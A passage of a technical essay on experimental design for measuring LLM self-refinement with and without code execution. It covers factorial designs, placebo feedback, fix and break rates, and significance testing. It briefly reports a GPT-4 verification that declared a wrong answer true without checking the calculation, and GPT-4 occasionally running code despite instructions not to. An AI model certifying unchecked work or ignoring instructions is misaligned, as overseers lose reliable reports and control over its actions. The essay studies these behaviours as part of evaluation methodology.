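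A rise of 42.9 points from an empty draft still suggests that something was wrong with the direct prompt. The two prompts were worded differently, and only the review prompt asked for a careful check for errors. The scaffold effect combines this change in wording with the addition of the empty function, so it may largely be another case of a second prompt with better instructions. A fifth condition, with the careful instructions but no draft, not even an empty function, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the empty function.

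When Ning and colleagues swapped the models' roles, the content of the drafts became very useful to the reviewer, but revision made the answers worse. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 26.8 points higher with Gemini Flash's drafts than with an empty draft. Its revised answers scored only 57.6 per cent, while the drafts had scored 89.9 per cent.

The swapped runs also suggest what would happen if a single model did both jobs, as in self-refinement. GPT-5-mini answered the LiveCodeBench problems directly in both arrangements, scoring 61.1 per cent in one and 59.5 in the other. With one model, the first bracket would be the difference between two such runs, which should average zero. Any remaining gain would have to come from the prompt or the draft, and x₄ would help to separate their effects.

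The design doesn't match computation, however, because revision uses two model calls while a direct answer from the second model uses one. It also doesn't include a majority vote for comparison. Ning and colleagues used the providers' default generation settings, so some of the scaffold effect could come from the review prompt leading a model to reason for longer.

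## Experiments that isolate the refinement step

A tool-matched baseline can show what refinement adds to a system that already runs code. To find out what refinement would add without an interpreter, or whether refinement and code execution make each other more effective, an experimenter has to test the model with neither technique, with each alone, and with both.

### Crossing execution with refinement

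The simplest such experiment is a two-by-two design, in which code execution is either off or on and refinement is either off or on. Take these invented scores, in per cent:

| | Draft | Refined answer |
|---|---|---|
| No code execution | 60 | 61 |
| Code execution | 72 | 76 |

Let Y(E, R) be the score in each condition. E is 1 with code execution and 0 without it, and R is 1 with refinement and 0 without it. The effect of each technique by itself is its gain over the plain draft:

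effect of execution = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 72 − 60 = 12

effect of refinement = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 61 − 60 = 1

The interaction is what refinement adds with code execution, minus what it adds without:

interaction = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] = 4 − 1 = 3

A study that compares only the plain draft with the complete system finds a gain of 16 points, which is the sum of all three:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 12 + 1 + 3 = 16

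The 3 points of interaction appear only when the model both refines its answers and has an interpreter, so neither technique alone accounts for them. Dividing all 16 points between the two therefore depends on which is added first. Adding the interpreter first gives 12 points to execution and 4 to refinement, while adding refinement first gives 15 to execution and 1 to refinement. Both splits are arithmetically correct. The earlier splits of the Self-Refine and CRITIC scores added the interpreter first, because the published results had no matching answers refined in words alone, so their figures for refinement include any interaction.

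Some studies instead report main effects, which average a factor's effect over the settings of the other factors. Here the main effect of execution is (12 + 15)/2 = 13.5 points, and that of refinement is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. These also add up to 16, because each includes half the interaction. But no team would gain 2.5 points by adding refinement, since the gain is 1 point without an interpreter and 4 with one.

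Each practical question needs its own pair of cells:

| Question | Comparison | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Should a team that can't run code add refinement? | 61 against 60 | Gain of 1 |
| Should a team that already runs code add refinement? | 76 against 72 | Gain of 4 |
| Should a team that already refines add an interpreter? | 76 against 61 | Gain of 15 |
| Which should a team with neither add first? | 72 against 61 | The interpreter, by 11 |
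| How much better is the complete system than a plain draft? | 76 against 60 | Gain of 16 |

The interaction can arise in two ways. Suppose a model's draft for the pen order leaves out the 48 pens in each box, and the model notices this on review. If it works in words, it still has to multiply 37 by 48 by 1.15, and a slip would leave the answer wrong despite the correction. With an interpreter, the same correction produces the right answer, although the model's criticism is no better. Alternatively, the interpreter might improve the criticism by showing the model that its draft gives an implausible total of 42.55.

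To tell these apart, the harness can run the programs but hide their output from the model, much as in CRITIC's condition without the tool. Execution then has three settings (off, hidden and shown), and the design needs one additional condition with refinement.

### When two aids overlap

Interactions can be negative too. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had GPT-5.2 translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They switched three aids on and off in all eight combinations: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search tool for looking up mathematical names, and drafts from a specialised model. Without the specialised drafts, these were the shares of translations that compiled and that two language-model judges both accepted as faithful:

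| | No search (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 19.75 | 33.00 |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25 | 62.00 |

The total gain splits like this:

62.00 − 19.75 = 41.50 + 13.25 − 12.50 = 42.25

Search added 13.25 points by itself but only 0.75 once the model had compiler feedback. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since an error message and a search can both reveal that a name doesn't exist. Removing search from the complete system would therefore make it look nearly useless, even though it helps the bare model a lot. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that changing one component at a time also can't reveal positive interactions, where two components help only in combination.

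The Lean experiment also shows how one badly matched cell can distort the estimated effects. GPT-5.2 made a single attempt when it had no aids but worked in a loop in the other conditions. The 41.5 points attributed to compiler feedback therefore include any gain GPT-5.2 would have made by retrying without the compiler. A two-by-two test of refinement needs a real refinement loop in the cell without code execution, even if the experimenter expects no gain from it.

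A negative interaction can also occur because scores with code execution are already close to the maximum. GPT-4 scored 97.2 per cent on GSM8K with Program of Thoughts, so refining those programs could have added at most 2.8 points. The questions have to be hard enough for the program drafts to fail fairly often.

### Finer controls

The two-by-two design treats execution and refinement as simple switches, but each changes several things at once. An interpreter does arithmetic, and it also leads the model to lay out its solution as a program. Refinement brings criticism along with more calls and more text in the prompt. Narrower controls can separate these:

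| Control | What it holds fixed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identical stored drafts | The quality of the starting answers | One unusual set of drafts affects every condition, and the saved text may omit hidden reasoning or files |
| Tool-matched baseline | The tools available | The model may use the tool only when revising, or repair its code several times within one "draft" |
| Tool access in only one stage | The number of drafting and revision steps | A revision that can't run code may lose points on arithmetic alone |
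| Uninformative feedback | The number of calls and the form of the feedback | The placebo may mislead the model, or differ in length |
| Code written but not run | The layout of the solution as a program | The model may ignore its code, or be poor at tracing it |
| A cap on tool calls | The kind of tool | The model can put several tests into one call, or waste its only call on a typing error |

Reusing stored drafts takes almost no extra computation and removes chance differences like those that may have contributed to the 7.3-point gap between the two GPT-3.5 baselines for Self-Refine. The same drafts can be reused only within a row of the two-by-two table, because a draft in words and a draft program are different texts.

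Matching the drafts isn't enough if the method changes between drafting and revising. Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues (2023), in *SCREWS*, showed this with ChatGPT on GSM8K. The model drafted its answers either as a chain of thought or by breaking the problem into smaller questions. It then judged each draft and rewrote those it thought were wrong, using either method:

| Drafting method | Draft (%) | Revised with a chain of thought (%) | Revised with smaller questions (%) |
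|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 71.64 | 73.00 | 73.69 |
| Smaller questions | 71.87 | 73.99 | 71.26 |

The model's score rose by 2.12 points when it drafted with smaller questions and revised with a chain of thought, but fell by 0.61 when it used smaller questions for both. The difference of 2.73 points amounts to 36 of the 1,319 problems, and no code ran in either case. Shridhar and colleagues therefore recommend changing methods between draft and revision, which is sensible if the goal is more right answers. But when the goal is to measure the value of revision itself, changing methods is a confound, just like switching from words to code.

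Giving the model an interpreter in only one stage shows when execution matters. In the invented example, suppose the model drafts in words, revises with the interpreter and scores 72 per cent, the same as program drafts written from scratch. The revision stage would then have added only access to the interpreter. A score well above 72 would suggest that the word draft or the criticism had helped. If the model has the interpreter only for drafting, a fall after revision is harder to interpret, because the model may have judged its work badly or judged it well and then made an arithmetic mistake.

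### Placebo feedback

A refinement experiment can replace real feedback with text of the same form that carries no useful information. This control is similar to the inactive pill in a medical trial, which is used to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tried this with three small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test consisted of 290 cases in which a model had already failed a programming task eight times. In each condition, the model made four more attempts. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the public tests and a set of tests that the prompt never showed. These counts follow from the totals and differences that İşcan reports:

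| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failing program | 8 |
| Its failing program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failing program and facts from running it | 26 |

The models solved 15 more cases with the real facts than with the placebo, which had the same code, instructions, template and number of bullet points. This suggests that the content of the feedback mattered. But the models did just as well when they started afresh with no feedback. Seeing the failing program had apparently made them worse, and the facts only made up for that. Without the fresh-attempt condition, the experiment would have looked like a clear success for execution feedback.

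The evidence is limited. The facts and the placebo differed in length and vocabulary, and their ranking reversed in a small separate sample. In follow-up tests on tasks the models still couldn't solve, real feedback did no better than a placebo. The models are also far weaker than the ones most people use for coding.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) used a different placebo in a study where models wrote test inputs to expose faults in programs. In one condition, the model received real feedback about which faults each earlier input had detected. In the placebo condition, the harness kept the template, the number of rounds and the number of detected faults, but randomly reassigned the inputs and the faults. Both conditions started from the same first response and used the same number of calls.

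Equal numbers of calls didn't guarantee equal numbers of usable inputs, because some responses were malformed or repeated an earlier input, so the researchers also ran the comparison with equal numbers of valid inputs. Shuffled feedback, unlike generic bullet points, is false. A model that trusts it may do worse than one that receives no feedback, which would exaggerate the value of the real feedback. Both studies included fresh attempts without feedback, which makes it possible to check for this harm.

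### Code that nobody runs

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and then works through it in words. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,113 problems such as arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks:

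| How the model answered | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoned in words | 17.21 |
| Wrote a program and traced it in words | 17.37 |
| Wrote a program, which Python ran | 48.84 |

Writing the program made almost no difference: the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change was −0.30 to +0.61 points. Running the same program added 31.47 points. Execution succeeded where the model's own tracing failed in 33.08 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.61 per cent.

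This fits poorly with the earlier test by Gao and colleagues, in which Codex did much worse when it had to state its program's result itself than when it reasoned in words. One likely reason is that Tong and colleagues asked their models to reason through the program before answering. An experimenter who uses this control should do the same, because otherwise the condition also measures how well a model can guess a program's output without reasoning through it.

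The result also may not carry over to word problems. Many of the tasks need long, exact calculations, which favours execution. In a word problem, writing a program could help a model organise the information even if the program is never run. The three conditions also did not include refinement. In a refinement study, the equivalent control would let the model revise its program and then trace the revised version itself. If the refined programs gain only when Python runs them, the gain depends on execution.

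### Keeping the program and removing the interpreter

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (February 2026), Koplow, Galanti and Poggio asked why tools help models with out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, which are unlike the training data. The benefit might come from the chance to reflect and revise, from approaching the problem as a programmer would, or from running the code. They designed an experiment to remove only the code execution.

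The task uses a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The rule has many terms, and the output flips once for every term that is true of the row. The model receives the first g terms and 32 new examples, and has to identify the next term. To do this, it must calculate how the known terms affect each example and cancel their effect, which leaves the contribution of the missing term. The amount of calculation grows with g, but a program can do it quickly. The model has to pick three inputs out of twelve, which gives 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.45 per cent of the time.

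Koplow and colleagues tested the "thinking" versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Without tools, both performed close to chance by g = 31. The models were also tested with a sandbox that ran their code and returned the result or error message, for up to ten rounds. Both did far better with the sandbox, and the larger model was nearly perfect at the greater depths.

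The execution control began with steps at g = 31 that a model had solved with the tool. The researchers kept the whole exchange in the model's context, including the successful program and its output, and told the model it could no longer run code. They supplied new examples for the next step, g = 32. The model made a prediction and could revise it up to three times. Each model had 500 trials.

The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.2 per cent (one correct answer) to 0, while the 30-billion-parameter model's stayed at 0.4 per cent (two correct answers). Guessing would produce about two correct answers. The models had a program that had just solved the same kind of problem and three chances to reconsider, but neither the program nor the extra chances helped once the models had to do the calculation themselves.

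This is strong evidence that execution was necessary for the gain on this task, but much weaker evidence about revision in general. The researchers had built a task that these models couldn't solve at that depth without running code, so almost every first prediction was wrong and the models had no reliable way to find a better one. On GSM8K, most drafts written in words are right and many errors are small enough that revision could fix them, so an execution control on such a benchmark could give a different result.

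In a second experiment, Koplow and colleagues varied the number of tool calls at g = 127. One call was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running its code, reading the result and fixing the program before it could solve the problem reliably.

In the two-by-two design, execution alone therefore accounts for much of the larger model's gain. For the smaller model, revision without execution achieved nothing and a single execution often wasn't enough, so a good part of its gain comes from the interaction between execution and revision. That part depended on both the interpreter and the model's ability to repair its code, so it shouldn't be credited to the interpreter alone or called unaided self-correction.

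Stronger models showed the same dependence on tools at greater depths. Koplow and colleagues tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 with and without code execution:

| Model and condition | Correct at g = 15 | Correct at g = 127 | Correct at g = 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Sol 5.6, with tools | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
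| Opus 4.8, with tools | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Another four of Sol's requests with tools at g = 255 ended in server errors. Sol solved 88 per cent of the problems even if those requests count as failures. The execution control covered only the two Qwen models, so these results show the effect of having the tool but not which part of using it mattered.

Extra computation probably does not explain the Qwen results. At g = 31, using the tool raised average token use by at most about 35 per cent, and the 30-billion-parameter model often used fewer tokens with the tool than without it.

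### Limiting code by instruction

Experimenters who can't change a hosted tool sometimes limit it through the prompt. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, did this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python while it answered. They used the MATH competition problems and changed only the instructions. The scores below are from the version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024:

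| Instruction about code | Share correct (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use no code | 60.80 | – |
| Use code only once | 67.58 | 6.78 |
| No restriction | 69.69 | 2.11 |
| Solve with code step by step, then verify with code | 73.54 | 3.85 |

Allowing a single use of code accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain of 12.74 points. With no limit on code use, the model could also react to an error or a strange result. For example, one problem was to find how long Jerry would wait for a bus that comes every 20 minutes, and the model's code returned −311 minutes. The model rejected this result because a wait can't be negative, got 331 twice while trying to fix the program, and then got the right answer, 18, with a different approach.

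However, the 2.11 points can't all be credited to such repairs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the unrestricted model also wrote its code in shorter pieces with reasoning in between, which may have prevented mistakes. The last instruction has a similar problem because it asks for both more code in the solution and a check at the end.

A further comparison isolates the checking stage better. In every condition, the model could use code to solve the problem, and it then verified its answer in words, with code, or not at all. Verification in words lowered the score from 69.69 to 69.29 per cent, with losses in four of seven subjects. Verification with code raised it to 73.54 per cent, with gains in all seven.

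In one failure, the model had to add up 16 terms of a sequence and used an incorrect formula, which gave 302,064 instead of 327,680. When it checked this answer in words, it wrote that it couldn't do the sum without a calculator or a programming language, but it still declared the method sound and the answer true. Without running code, it checked only whether the approach looked reasonable, although it had been asked to check the calculation.

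Telling a model not to use code is a weaker control than disabling the tool, because the model can disobey. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 still ran code occasionally when told not to, especially on very difficult problems. They judged this negligible, and it probably changed the score little. But any effect would raise the baseline on the questions where code is most useful, making execution look less valuable than it is. The instruction could also change how the model reasons, not just whether it runs code.

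Instructing a model to avoid code is an imperfect restriction, but it gives a better control than comparing the model with a different one that cannot run code. The paper's introduction compares the unrestricted model's 69.7 per cent with a published score of 42.2 per cent for ordinary GPT-4, a gap of 27.5 points. The gap is only 8.9 points when the comparison is with the same model instructed to avoid code. Different prompts and versions of GPT-4 could account for much of the difference between the two gaps.

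When the experimenter controls the harness, the best approach is to disable code execution and tell the model it is disabled, as Koplow and colleagues did. Otherwise the model may write a program and wait for output that never comes, and the condition will measure the effect of that confusion instead of refinement. With execution disabled, the log of tool calls should be empty.

The two versions of the study by Zhou and colleagues also show how much the choice of baseline can change a reported improvement. Their best system wrote 16 solutions to each problem, verified them with code and took a vote in which verified answers counted for more, scoring 84.32 per cent. The 2023 version reported this as an improvement of 14.63 points over a single unverified solution. The 2024 version added a second baseline, a plain vote over 16 unverified solutions, which scored 79.88 per cent. Verification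 and the weighted vote therefore added 4.44 points, and the other 10.19 came from writing more solutions.

### A minimum design for a small budget

With little money, an experimenter can still fill all four cells of the two-by-two table. One round of refinement on 200 questions would be enough to start with:

1. Have the model draft an answer to every question in words, with execution disabled, and save the drafts.
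2. Have it write feedback on those drafts and revise them, still in words.
3. Have it draft a program for every question, and save the programs.
4. Have it write feedback on the programs and revise them, and then run both the drafts and the revisions.

Each draft takes one model call and each refinement takes two, which makes six calls per question and 1,200 in total. Running the programs locally costs almost nothing. Both drafting prompts should contain every requirement of the task, and the feedback prompts should differ only where they refer to words or code. Zhang and colleagues followed this principle by changing only the section of their instructions that described the tools.

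In this version the model never sees what its programs return, so the comparison in each row tests the model's own judgement. If the system under study uses execution feedback, the experimenter should add a third set of revisions in which the model sees the output. These revisions start from the saved programs and take another 400 calls.

The next 400 calls should generate two new programs per question. A majority vote over these two and the saved draft uses as many calls as one round of refinement. If refined programs beat single drafts but not the vote, the extra attempts may explain the gain. A placebo is worth adding only if the study makes a claim about the content of the feedback, and unexecuted code only if it makes a claim about the benefit of writing in code.

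If even this design takes too many calls, the experimenter should drop the cells without code, provided that the real system will always have an interpreter. The remaining cells (program drafts, their revisions and the vote) take five calls per question, or 1,000 in total. In the invented example, they would still show the 4-point gain that matters to a team with an interpreter, but not whether the model would improve its answers in words.

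The number of conditions grows quickly as factors are added, and four factors with two settings each make 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* tested eight of the 16, chosen so that the main effect of each factor stayed separate from the interaction of any two. But a half-size design of this kind mixes the interaction between execution and refinement with the interaction between the other two factors, and no analysis of those eight scores can separate them. The chosen half can also leave out the most promising combination, which the researchers had to add as an extra condition. To learn how execution and refinement work together, it is better to test all four of their combinations and keep everything else fixed.

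## Reading small gains: fixes, breaks and uncertainty

On a 200-question test, a gain of one percentage point is two more correct answers. The model may have fixed two wrong drafts and left the rest unchanged, or it may have fixed 22 and broken 20. Both give the same score, but the first result suggests careful revision, while the second looks much more like chance.

### When revision pays

Let a₀ be the share of drafts that are right. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. After revision, the right answers are the right drafts that survived plus the wrong drafts that the model fixed:

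a₁ = a₀(1 − b) + (1 − a₀)f

Subtracting a₀ gives the gain:

a₁ − a₀ = (1 − a₀)f − a₀b

Revision therefore helps only if

f / b > a₀ / (1 − a₀)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same accounting to compare models in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Reitich (2026) pointed out in *Correction and Corruption* that the threshold rises steeply as more drafts are right. When 75 per cent of drafts are right, there are three right drafts for every wrong one, so the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the break rate for the score to rise. At 95 per cent it has to be more than 19 times the break rate, so if revision breaks more than one in 19 right drafts, the score falls even if the model fixes every wrong one.

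Three of the GSM8K results below come from Yang and colleagues. The Phi-4 result comes from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*

| Model | Drafts right (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | f / b | Ratio needed | Right after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2 |
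| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 14.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 75 | 22.3 | 95.9 |

Llama3-8B had the highest break rate of the four models but gained the most. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed more than a quarter of its wrong drafts and still ended up slightly worse. Qwen2.5-72B fixed far fewer, but it hardly ever broke a right answer.

Changing the prompt tends to move the fix and break rates in the same direction. Yang and colleagues normally just asked the question again. When they told Llama3-8B to look for errors instead, its fix rate rose from 44.9 to 47.9 per cent, but its break rate rose from 8.3 to 22.3 per cent. For the same drafts, the formula then gives a loss of about 2 points instead of a gain of 7.

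Low draft scores make revision look good because they leave many wrong answers to fix and few correct ones to break. In Zhang's tests, only 17.4 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's drafts were correct, and revision raised its score by 25.5 points even though it made 19.1 per cent of those correct drafts wrong. The low draft score may reflect the prompt or the answer extraction more than the model, since the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0 per cent in tests by Yang and colleagues.

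### What an interpreter does to the threshold

Code execution raises initial accuracy, a₀, so revision has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break. When Program of Thoughts raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.0 to 97.2 per cent, the ratio of fix rate to break rate needed for revision to break even rose from 11.5 to about 35. With a fix rate of 10 per cent and a break rate of 0.5 per cent, revision would add 0.3 points to accuracy for the worded answers and subtract 0.2 points for the programs. An experimenter would see a negative interaction between execution and refinement, even though the model had judged its work equally well in both conditions.

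The rates may change, though, because an interpreter removes calculation mistakes, which may be the easiest to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classed 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, against 22 per cent for a stronger DeepSeek model, and GPT-3.5 corrected a larger share of its errors. This compares different models, so it only suggests what happens when one model gains an interpreter.

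Execution feedback can also raise the fix rate, f, by exposing a bug, or lower the break rate, b, by indicating to the model that its program works. In the CRITIC experiment, ChatGPT's fix rate was 7.5 times its break rate, well above the 2.6 times needed for a net gain. But error messages can't help when a wrong program runs without producing one. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), where models translated problems into formal languages, 1,230 of 1,495 wrong outputs ran without an error message.

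Extra information can also do harm. When Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, the model broke 28. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100. That material wasn't execution output, but the result is a good reason to measure the break rate again whenever the feedback changes.

### Three problems out of 1,319

Suppose a model answers the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and then revises every answer:

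| | Revision right | Revision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 959 | 30 | 989 |
| Draft wrong | 33 | 297 | 330 |
| Total | 992 | 327 | 1,319 |

The fix rate is 33/330, or 10 per cent, and the break rate is 30/989, or 3.0 per cent. Their ratio of 3.3 is just above the 3.0 needed for a gain, so the score rises by three problems, about 0.2 points. Revision changed the outcome on 63 problems, but a reader who saw only the two scores might think it had done almost nothing. With the same fixes and no breaks, the score would have risen by 2.5 points.

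More rounds wouldn't help much at these rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) calculates the chance that a single question is answered correctly after many revisions if the fix and break rates stay constant. Applied roughly to the whole test, its formula gives a limit of f/(f + b), which is 76.7 per cent here.

McNemar's test checks whether 33 fixes against 30 breaks is more lopsided than chance would produce. It dates from 1947, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still recommends it for pass-or-fail results on the same problems. The 1,256 problems whose outcome didn't change carry no information about whether the draft or the revision is better, so the test ignores them. If revision had no tendency either way, each of the other 63 would be like a coin toss. With the continuity correction used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence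 in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is:

χ² = (|33 − 30| − 1)² / (33 + 30) = 4/63 ≈ 0.06

The test statistic would have to reach about 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Sixty-three coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 33 to 30 about 80 per cent of the time. For a convincing result, at least 40 of the 63 changes would have to be fixes, with the other 23 breaks, for a net gain of 1.3 points.

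The same counts give an interval for the gain. Its standard error is

√(63 − 3²/1,319) / 1,319 ≈ 0.6 points

so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.0 to +1.4 points. Treating the drafts and revisions as answers to two unrelated sets of problems would widen it to 3.3 points either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accordingly recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages.

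A net gain of three problems can't be statistically significant, whatever the mix of fixes and breaks. Even in the strongest case, three fixes and no breaks, the result is no more surprising than three coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in four. Significance requires at least six fixes with no breaks, a gain of 0.45 points on GSM8K. Self-Refine's published gains of 0.2 points without labels, or about three problems, are therefore indistinguishable from zero, even though its counts of fixes and breaks are unpublished.

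Two gains of similar size can differ in statistical significance. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro revised its answers to BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the open-ended questions it fixed 1.8 per cent of all answers and broke 0.4 per cent, a statistically significant gain of 1.4 points. On the multiple-choice questions it fixed 4.0 per cent and broke 2.9 per cent, and the gain of 1.1 points was not significant. Significance also depends on the number of questions, but breaks made up a far larger share of the changes on the multiple-choice questions.

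### Which answers GPT-3.5 changed

Huang and colleagues also examined how their models changed their answers. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5 kept its draft answer on 74.7 per cent of GSM8K problems, which happens to equal its final accuracy. It broke more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. It also replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, which doesn't affect the score. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their draft answers more often.

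On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed its answers more readily. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the wrong options, which often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. They concluded that self-correction depends mainly on keeping the model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed about 334 answers, for a net loss of about 16 problems. The net loss alone isn't enough to judge the evidence. Sixteen breaks and no fixes would almost certainly mean that revision did harm, but with 158 breaks and 142 fixes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

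Reitich shows how much a reader can work out about fixes and breaks when a study gives only the scores. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round. Only nine drafts were wrong, so it made between 0 and 9 fixes and between 8 and 17 breaks. The loss is significant with 0 fixes and 8 breaks (p = 0.008), but not with 9 fixes and 17 breaks (p = 0.17). With labels in the loop, GPT-4 couldn't break any right drafts, so its rise from 191 to 195 must have come from exactly four fixes.

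Zhang's records contain two GSM8K results in which revision barely changed the number of right answers. OLMo-3-7B had 533 before revision and 533 after, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216. Phi-4's result reflects the model's revisions, which made 27 fixes and 31 breaks. OLMo's mostly reflects a rule in the harness, which kept the model's draft in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default, so there were no fixes or breaks. Phi-4's figures need some caution, since about half of its drafts hit the limit on reasoning length.

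### Repeated runs

Fixes and breaks also appear when a model simply answers the same problem twice, without revising. If it has an even chance of solving a problem, a second independent draft has a one-in-four chance of looking like a fix and the same chance of looking like a break, so about 126 such problems would produce 63 changes. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, which makes its output fairly random, so some of its 334 changes may have had little to do with the feedback.

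A second set of fresh drafts shows how many changes to expect from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to fixed questions from the noise in the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the noise in the answers, which was the larger part in most of the comparisons Wang examined. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis doesn't pair their results by question. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between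 2 and 4.

For refinement, an experimenter would generate several draft answers to each question, revise each one and average the gains for that question. The standard error should then come from the variation between those averages. Counting ten answers to each of 200 questions as 2,000 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects this by treating answers to the same question as a cluster. Revising one stored draft ten times isn't enough, because it leaves out the randomness in drafting.

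Repeating each question reduces variance only up to a limit. In an example by Miller, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### An interval for the interaction

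In the invented two-by-two experiment, refinement added 1 point without code execution and 4 points with it. Suppose the test had 200 questions, with these changes:

| | Fixes | Breaks | Gain (points) | McNemar's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code execution | 6 | 4 | 1 | p = 0.75 |
| Code execution | 9 | 1 | 4 | p = 0.02 |

It is tempting to conclude that refinement works only with an interpreter, because one gain is significant and the other isn't. But neither test compares the two gains. For that, the experimenter needs all four scores on each question i:

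dᵢ = [Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(1, 0)] − [Yᵢ(0, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0)]

The interaction is the average of dᵢ, which is 3 points here. Its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the gains in the two rows are uncorrelated across questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.3 to +7.3. This interval includes zero, so the experiment is compatible with no interaction.

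Interactions are hard to detect because an interaction is the difference between two noisy gains, and their variances add. If each gain has variance v, the interaction has variance 2v. The main effect of refinement is the average of the two gains, and its variance is v/2. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many questions as detecting a main effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large.

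Miller's sample-size formula puts numbers on this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 5 per cent level, the number of questions must be about

n = 7.85 × variance / δ²

With the variances in this example, detecting a 3-point main effect takes about 215 questions, and detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 860. The 200-question design could reliably detect only interactions of about 6 points or more, and even a test on the whole GSM8K test set would miss many interactions smaller than 2.4 points.

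Adding conditions doesn't make up for a shortage of questions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five models under 27 combinations of prompt instructions and collected 22,140 results, but every comparison between two conditions for one model used the same 164 problems. In a study of execution and refinement, a fixed budget is better used to run more questions in the four cells, then to repeat runs once the questions run out.

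## What refinement adds when no code is run

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost every new system in its collection bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as execution or retrieval, and that papers on purely intrinsic self-correction, which uses no such signal, have become rare. In the direct tests from 2025 and 2026, open-ended requests to improve an answer mostly had small or negative effects. Gains were clearest when the model could check its answer against explicit requirements or when its developers had trained it to revise.

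### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Mathematics makes up 32 per cent of the problems, the humanities and social sciences 19 per cent and law 14 per cent. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1 per cent of them appropriate.

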